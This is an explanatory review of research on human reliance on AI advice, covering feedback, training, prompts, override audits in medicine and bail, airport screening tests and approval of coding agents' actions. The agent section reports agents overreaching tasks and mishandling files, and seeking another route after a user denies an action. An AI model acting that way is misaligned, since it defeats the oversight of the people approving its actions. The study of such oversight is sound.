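Feedback made people less likely to accept wrong advice from an adviser that had always been wrong, but more likely to accept it from one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues did not test the difference between 67% and 38% separately, but with around 50 people per group it is about three standard errors. Averaged over the two records, people accepted wrong advice 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it. People given feedback had learned to judge the adviser, but this did not help them recognise that a trusted adviser was now wrong.

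It was reasonable for participants to place some trust in an adviser that had been right four times out of four. But the result should concern organisations with very reliable tools, because feedback that mostly confirms the AI is right may teach people to accept its rare errors. The experiment can't show how feedback affected people's acceptance of right advice on the fifth question, because all the advice on that question was wrong.

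The first experiment, in which all 123 participants received feedback, tested both right and wrong advice on the fifth question and included an adviser that had been right half the time. This time the question was one the participant had little confidence about. People accepted 76% of right advice and 82% of wrong advice. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no hint that they could tell right advice from wrong. They were right on 51% of these questions before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

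Feedback did change how much people relied on the adviser. When the adviser contradicted them, acceptance rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth if it was always right, and fell from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. In a second experiment, without feedback, acceptance did not change systematically. By the fifth conversation, people accepted the advice 90% of the time after a perfect record and 89% after four errors.

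People without feedback had some ability to detect bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of right advice that contradicted them and 48% of wrong advice. They had felt confident about these questions, so they probably knew enough to find fault with a bad argument. The difference disappeared when the AI gave only its answer, without any conversation. But people who resisted the AI's bad arguments did not conclude that it was unreliable, and still trusted it on the next question.

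These experiments each lasted a single session and gave feedback on at most seven questions. They can't show whether people still apply the lesson the following week, or whether they keep checking after a long run of good advice.

### Distrust after seeing errors

Feedback can also backfire by showing people the AI's mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this problem algorithm aversion in 2015. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the finding that people lose confidence in an AI system faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. If the system is still more accurate than they are, this general distrust makes their decisions worse.

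He and colleagues cite later work by Logg and others in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, and a second study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could modify its advice. The second study doesn't show whether people modified the right forecasts.

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues gave every participant feedback and compared reactions to AI and human advisers. They didn't tell participants whether their adviser was an AI or a human, although 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly. In the last conversation, people accepted the AI's advice 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 55% if it had been right in two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

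Mistakes therefore reduced people's reliance on the AI much more than their reliance on a human adviser, as Dietvorst and colleagues would have expected. But people had relied on the AI more at the start, and even after the drop they followed it at least as often as a human adviser with the same record. The drop was not an overreaction, since the adviser's record was no better than a coin toss.

Across both records, people accepted 78% of the AI's right advice and 63% of its wrong advice in the last conversation, a borderline significant difference. The gap was larger for human advisers, whose right advice people accepted 65% of the time and wrong advice 33% of the time. People may find it easier to tell when a person is arguing for something false than when an AI is, but the difference between the two kinds of adviser could be due to chance.

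The first experiment hints more clearly that distrust can spread to good advice. After the adviser had given four right answers or four wrong ones, Jones and colleagues measured how far people's confidence moved towards its position. They expected a bad record to make people think harder and so favour right advice over wrong. Instead, the advantage of right advice over wrong was 28 points smaller after the bad record than after the good one. This was one of many tests and only just significant, but we would expect this result if people had stopped listening to the adviser.

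Feedback also didn't teach people why the adviser was wrong. Those who had the consistently wrong adviser thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

### Training with failures

An organisation can let staff experience the AI's errors in training, before those errors can cause harm. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen rare failures of the aid in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. People who checked little were more likely to follow a false diagnosis, but not all of them did.

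This result supports using planted errors in training to increase checking. More checking should help people catch wrong advice, but the result doesn't show whether they also became more likely to reject correct advice. Extra checking also takes time in live work, and preventing errors may or may not justify that time.

He and colleagues cite a later study by Chiang and Yin, in which a short lesson taught people that a machine-learning model may perform worse on data unlike the data it learned from. The lesson reduced over-reliance on the model for such data. Teaching people where to expect errors is promising because it gives them a reason to doubt some advice more than the rest. But He and colleagues' summary covers only over-reliance, so it doesn't show whether the lesson changed how often people accepted correct advice.

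A course that shows only failures would make the AI look like the adviser that was always wrong. Practice cases, like test cases, should therefore include correct advice too. If they contain more errors than the real tool makes, trainers should explain how rarely the tool is wrong in actual use.

### A tutorial on one's own mistakes

He and colleagues tried to correct people's view of their own ability. They asked 249 people to answer four-option logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about two thirds of the time. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. They then answered four more, and some of them received a tutorial that showed the correct answer to each question and explained why any wrong answer they had given was wrong. The AI was wrong on two of these four, so the tutorial also showed that the AI made mistakes. Participants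 then answered a final six questions.

The tutorial seemed to have opposite effects on people who had overrated themselves and those who had underrated themselves. The table shows how both groups handled wrong advice, measured by relative self-reliance (RSR), and right advice, measured by relative AI reliance (RAIR).

| | Overrated themselves: before | After | Underrated themselves: before | After |
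|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSR (wrong advice) | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| RAIR (right advice) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Right final answers | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |

The 50 people who had overrated themselves got better at keeping their correct answers and accepting correct advice, though neither gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The 37 who had underrated themselves got significantly worse at both. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group feel superior to the AI, partly because it showed them the AI's errors.

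Luck is a simpler explanation. He and colleagues sorted people by comparing their estimated score with their actual score on the first six questions. Those who had been lucky on these questions were likely to have underrated themselves, and those who had been unlucky were likely to have overrated themselves. Such luck usually doesn't carry over to the next six questions, so even without a tutorial, people who underrated themselves would be expected to do worse and people who overrated themselves to do better.

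Much of the variation in these scores was probably luck. Over the 12 questions before and after the tutorial, individual scores had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If everyone had been equally able and every question equally hard, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 14 points. RSR is even less reliable, because each set contained only two pieces of wrong advice, so one decision could move a person's ratio from 0 to 0.5 or 1.

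Comparing people with and without the tutorial avoids this problem. On the last six questions, He and colleagues found no significant effect of the tutorial on accuracy or on any measure of reliance. They attribute this to the benefit for one group cancelling the harm to the other, but the tutorial may instead have had very little effect on either. A fair test of the harm would compare people who underrated themselves by the same amount, with and without the tutorial.

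People did estimate their own scores more accurately after the tutorial. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the average error fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. But some of that improvement would also be expected without the tutorial, because the group was selected for bad estimates. So the tutorial is weak evidence that correcting people's self-image helps, and weak evidence that it can do harm.

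### Time pressure and prompts to think first

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per question overrode wrong advice about as often as people with no time limit, even though more time should help if people accept wrong advice because they are in a hurry. The people with the time limit accepted right advice less often, perhaps partly because some ran out of time before entering an answer. There was no reliable sign that time pressure changed how well people chose between good and bad advice.

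Time made more difference to what happened after people rejected wrong advice. Across the three experiments, about a quarter of these rejections were failed overrides. The share was more than two thirds under time pressure and only about one in eight with payment and feedback. People in a hurry may sense that the advice is wrong but have no time to find a better answer.

Other researchers have tried to make people think by changing the procedure, an approach they call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in 2021. People saw the AI's advice only on request, had to decide before seeing it, or had to wait for it. According to He and colleagues, these procedures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Their summary doesn't cover correct advice, but in experiments by Kokje and colleagues, people accepted correct advice less often when it was delayed.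 The 2021 study also found that people disliked the procedures that worked best.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues applied the idea to longer AI output. They asked 214 people to review an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

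People who received the prompt about assumptions missed the fewest errors and wrongly faulted the fewest sound drafts. But the only significant difference in missed errors was between this prompt and the "what if" prompt, which did worst. Neither differed significantly from the control group. The differences in wrongly faulting sound drafts could all have been due to chance.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict these results. It reports that the assumptions prompt more than halved the odds of an accurate response compared with no prompt. But it also ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, and it shows the tasks with errors as easier, although people found them harder. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted mistakes as successes. If so, it shows that the prompt more than halved the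 odds of a mistake, which would be much better evidence for the prompt than the raw comparison. Until somebody checks the data, the prompt is promising but unproven.

People also misjudged what helped them. They rated the two prompts together as more helpful than the assumptions prompt alone, although the combination did no better. Employers who rely on staff preferences to choose a prompt could easily pick the wrong one.

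In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six kinds of support for people choosing meals to manage diabetes. The 108 participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of the six kinds of support. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy. Asking people to reflect on the AI's questions, or to enter their own confidence, did not, but with only 18 people per kind of support, the study could have missed a useful effect.

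Their results for right and wrong advice combine all six designs, so they can't show whether any design was better than the others at helping people tell right advice from wrong. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers, or 46%. When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers, or 42%. People were therefore slightly more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, which gives no sign that they could tell right advice from wrong.

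### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

A prompt that helps one person may be wrong for another, or for the same person at a different time. People who trust the AI too much need a reason to doubt it, while people who trust it too little need a reason to listen. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) built an assistant that adapts to how much the user trusts it.

Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 cases, giving a first answer, seeing the AI's answer and its confidence, and then making a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the AI was wrong and the doctors had first disagreed with it, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right,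 they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The assistant used these ratings to decide what to show next. When trust was low, it gave an explanation supporting its answer, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason report that these explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. People rejected right advice less often when they saw supporting explanations, and accepted wrong advice less often when they saw counter-explanations. Forcing people to pause also reduced how often they accepted wrong advice, but not how often they rejected right advice.

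Those results show how each explanation affects the mistake it is meant to prevent, but not how it affects the opposite mistake. That effect matters because the explanations are chosen without knowing whether the advice is wrong. The AI was right in 71% of the cases in most of these experiments, so an assistant that gave reasons against its own advice whenever trust was high would usually be giving reasons against a right answer. The gain in accuracy suggests that the benefits outweighed this harm overall, but it can't show how much of the gain came from better discrimination, because moving a person's threshold closer to the best one would also raise accuracy.

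The method also depends on asking people after every case how much they trust the AI, which would soon annoy a busy doctor. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but none of their methods was accurate enough to identify when trust was too high or too low. Their participants also learned the right answer after every case, so their trust could follow the AI's actual performance. Without that feedback, the assistant would adapt to trust that may have little to do with how good its advice is.

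## Checking overrides in live work

Most organisations that use AI advice can easily count how often staff override it, because the software stores both the advice and the decision. But the count is a poor measure of judgement. In the running example, B, who tossed a coin, overrode almost as many recommendations as C, the best reviewer.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and two reviewers each override 20 cases, a rate of 2%. One reviewer overrides all 20 errors, while the other picks cases at random and so, on average, corrects 0.4 errors and changes 19.6 right answers to wrong ones.

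Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before bail judges stood for re-election, they were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and the rates at which released defendants missed court or committed new offences changed little.

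The override rate in the log is sometimes wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) studied software that used fixed rules to warn emergency doctors in Seoul about their prescriptions. The log classed 200 of the 382 alerts examined as overridden. But the patients' records showed that many doctors had dropped a prescription after an alert and then entered it again within 48 hours. With these cases included, doctors had overridden 355 alerts, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were really overrides.

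### Expert review of drug alerts

Hospitals have long checked overrides after the fact. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies and describes the usual method. A team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and clinical experience. Reviewers then read the patient's chart and check whether the doctor's reason for overriding, such as "will monitor", meets the criteria.

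Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts in these studies, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The table compares the Seoul study with *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which examined drug interactions in primary care.

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
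|---|---|---|
| Kidney-related, outpatients | 78% | 85 of 289 (29%) |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 338 of 496 (68%) |
| Mostly dose and kidney alerts, Seoul | 93% | 340 of 355 (96%) |

Nearly all the overrides in Seoul were justified, but a manager who looked only at override rates would worry most about Seoul. The pass rates aren't strictly comparable, because each team wrote its own criteria and sampled differently. The primary care reviewers, for instance, drew eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most.

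Park and colleagues also checked alerts that doctors had accepted, which most such studies leave out. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were right for the patient, and doctors overrode 15 of those (54%, 95% confidence interval 36% to 70%). An audit of overrides alone would have found 96% of them justified, and would not have shown how often doctors overrode correct alerts. Park and colleagues suggest that doctors had got into the habit of overriding alerts because so many were irrelevant.

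Their reviewers often disagreed, though. Their agreement on whether the doctor had responded appropriately was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed. One likely reason is that the Seoul software didn't ask doctors why they overrode an alert, so reviewers had to guess.

### When nobody learns the outcome

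When a bail judge detains someone an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. A chart review can't supply this information because it isn't in the file. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem for a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. By law, bail judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses court or is arrested again before trial. In 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

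Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 (20%) commit misconduct. If the algorithm also released 80, it would choose those with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 70 of those 80, and 12 of the 70 committed misconduct. The other ten stayed in jail. If none of the ten would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate would be 12 out of 80, or 15%. If all of them would have, it would be 22 out of 80, or 27.5%. The judge's 20% could be worse or better than the algorithm's rate. With the real data, this kind of best-case and worst-case reasoning put the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%.

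Other judges' decisions can supply the missing information, because the rota assigns defendants to judges almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone with low scores. If judges who release 90% of this low-score group see a misconduct rate of 17%, and judges who release 95% see 17.5%, then extending the line to 100% gives 18%. The algorithm's misconduct rate would have been two percentage points lower than our judge's, with just as many people released.

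Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more of them, will override it often and still perform the same as the algorithm in this comparison.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random ones. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The judges who beat the algorithm and those who did worse overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on the measures the algorithm used, so nobody could have told the two groups apart by their override rates.

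The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

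This is strong evidence that overrides can do harm overall, assuming the judges were pursuing only the aim the law allows. It is less useful for managing individuals, because even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to reliably identify the good judges.

### Withholding the advice

Where it is safe, an organisation can also hide the advice in a random sample of cases and compare those decisions with the ones people make when they see the advice. This shows how much the advice changes what people do and how well they would do without it.

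In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment close to this, in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's risk predictions did not. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may find it easier to release somebody if they can later point to a recommendation. Judges may therefore accept some advice because it helps them justify the decision, rather than because they agree with it.

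Such a comparison measures influence, but the outcomes must be known to tell whether that influence was good. A lender can learn some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applications its staff refuse, though some of those loans will go bad. A court could hardly release people at random for the same purpose.

### Planted tests at airports

Airports use a system called threat image projection to test baggage screeners while they work. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's real bag, records whether the screener spots it, and tells them it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images on average. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a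 minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The airports' measure covers only threats caught, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. Planted images can also be too easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, 34% of the images appeared to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images projected onto loose items in trays, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. If screeners learn to spot the fakes, their scores will overstate how well they find real threats.

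Tests of this kind may improve people's performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for rare letters among similar shapes. Adding displays with a planted letter helped them find a larger share of the rare letters that were not planted, without a measurable rise in false alarms. But when the students were looking for both T and O and every planted letter was a T, they got no better at finding O. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often.

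An organisation that plants only wrong dates in its AI advice may therefore teach its staff to look only for wrong dates. Planted errors should cover the range of mistakes the AI makes. However, the searches in these studies were simple and done by students, and US data on airport screeners' performance are classified. Becker and colleagues do cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system and screeners found the work more engaging.

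### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that run commands or change files often need a person's permission first. Each request is a piece of advice ("run this command"), and denying it is an override. These decisions differ from a doctor's or a judge's mainly in number, since one person may face hundreds in a day.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Neither figure shows whether they choose well. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who denies 3% of commands denies 30 in every 1,000, and at least 29 of those are safe. Users may also reject a good plan because they prefer another approach.

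Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through many requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

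An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers caught six, so in this test human approval would have added very little to the check. Anthropic used the study to justify making its automated check the default, but doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the check refused, so the study doesn't establish which was better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. The testers also weren't working on their own code, which they might have guarded more carefully.

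People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment that also tracked whether the agent could finish its work. Participants who reviewed actions as they came up allowed 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%), while completion of the required actions remained high. Each participant faced seven actions that went beyond the task, so bad requests were far more common than in the Anthropic study.

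*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people about more actions can make oversight less safe, because every request uses up some of their attention. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a week, ten of them dangerous. If a filter sends a reviewer 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches half of those eight, four dangerous actions are stopped. If the reviewer has to check all 1,000 and catches only 10% of the dangerous ones, just one is stopped.

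Some requests also don't give people the information they need to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do. By the information standard, a user who approves it may have made no error of judgement, and the fault lies in the request.

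Approval logs leave out whatever users have allowed in advance. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users.

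Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That may be true, but users who no longer approve each step can only intervene by interrupting, so we would expect more interruptions even if they were paying less attention. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. Users gave missing context or corrected the agent in 32% of them, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

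Rising approval is no better a measure of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. It also points out that agents look for another way to proceed after a denial. A log can therefore record an override even though the action later went ahead, as with the re-entered prescriptions in Seoul.

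### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include some in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

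Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. An organisation should check which date now applies to its system.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a risk that providers will try to meet the awareness duty by just printing a notice. They argue that the law requires measures that work, because Article 14 calls for effective oversight. The written warning that Peters and Scharlau tested changed people's behaviour very little, which supports this argument. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that deployers should share the duty, because workload and working conditions contribute to automation bias and the provider doesn't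 control them.

Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this may encourage providers to design systems that people override too often. The provider would look compliant, while the needless overrides would harm the deployer and the people affected. But they add that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep humans in charge of decisions, and that oversight meant to reduce risk may fit better with too much correction than too little.

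The reply is convincing where a missed error does much more harm than a needless override, but not where overriding is the dangerous choice, as when an official rejects correct advice to grant someone asylum. The law would be easier to defend if it required overseers to watch for both missed errors and needless overrides.

Enforcement will be difficult in any case. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision can rarely prove automation bias, and that there may be no agreed right answer to compare it with on questions such as fairness. They expect courts to depend on experts who examine the records, for example by checking time stamps for decisions made too quickly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which a person studies many decisions and can change the system or the work around it. Courts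 will probably need evidence from systemic oversight.

### A procedure for an organisation

1. Log the advice, the version of the AI, whether the person opened the advice, the final decision, the time taken and the reason for any override. Keep following the case for a few days, in case somebody reverses the decision or an agent gets round it. For agents, also log what users have approved in advance.
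2. Every quarter, draw random samples of both overridden and accepted advice. Have specialists decide those cases again without seeing the advice or the first decision.
3. Plant a few test cases in the queue, with right advice as well as wrong, to measure how people handle errors too rare for the samples to catch.
4. Where it is safe, hide the advice in a small random share of cases, to find out how well people do without it.
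5. Use the audit to estimate two rates: the share of wrong advice that people accept and the share of right advice that they override.

Suppose an insurer's AI recommends paying or refusing 10,000 claims in a quarter, and handlers override 500 of the recommendations. The insurer audits 200 of the overrides and 400 of the recommendations that handlers accepted.

| | All claims | Audited | Audit result | Estimate for all claims |
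|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 500 | 200 | 120 justified, 80 needless | 300 justified, 200 needless |
| Accepted | 9,500 | 400 | 8 errors missed | 190 errors missed |

wrong advice accepted = 190 ÷ (190 + 300) = 39%

right advice overridden = 200 ÷ (200 + 9,310) = 2.1%

The first rate depends heavily on the eight missed errors. With chance variation in that number alone, the rate could be from about 24% to 55%. Auditing 1,600 acceptances and finding the same proportion of errors would narrow the range to about 31% to 47%. Extra effort should therefore go into checking accepted advice, although most audits examine overrides.

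The insurer should read the two rates together, because general distrust of the advice would also lower the first. If handlers began to override 6% of correct advice, they would make nearly 400 more needless overrides a quarter, but could catch at most 190 more errors.
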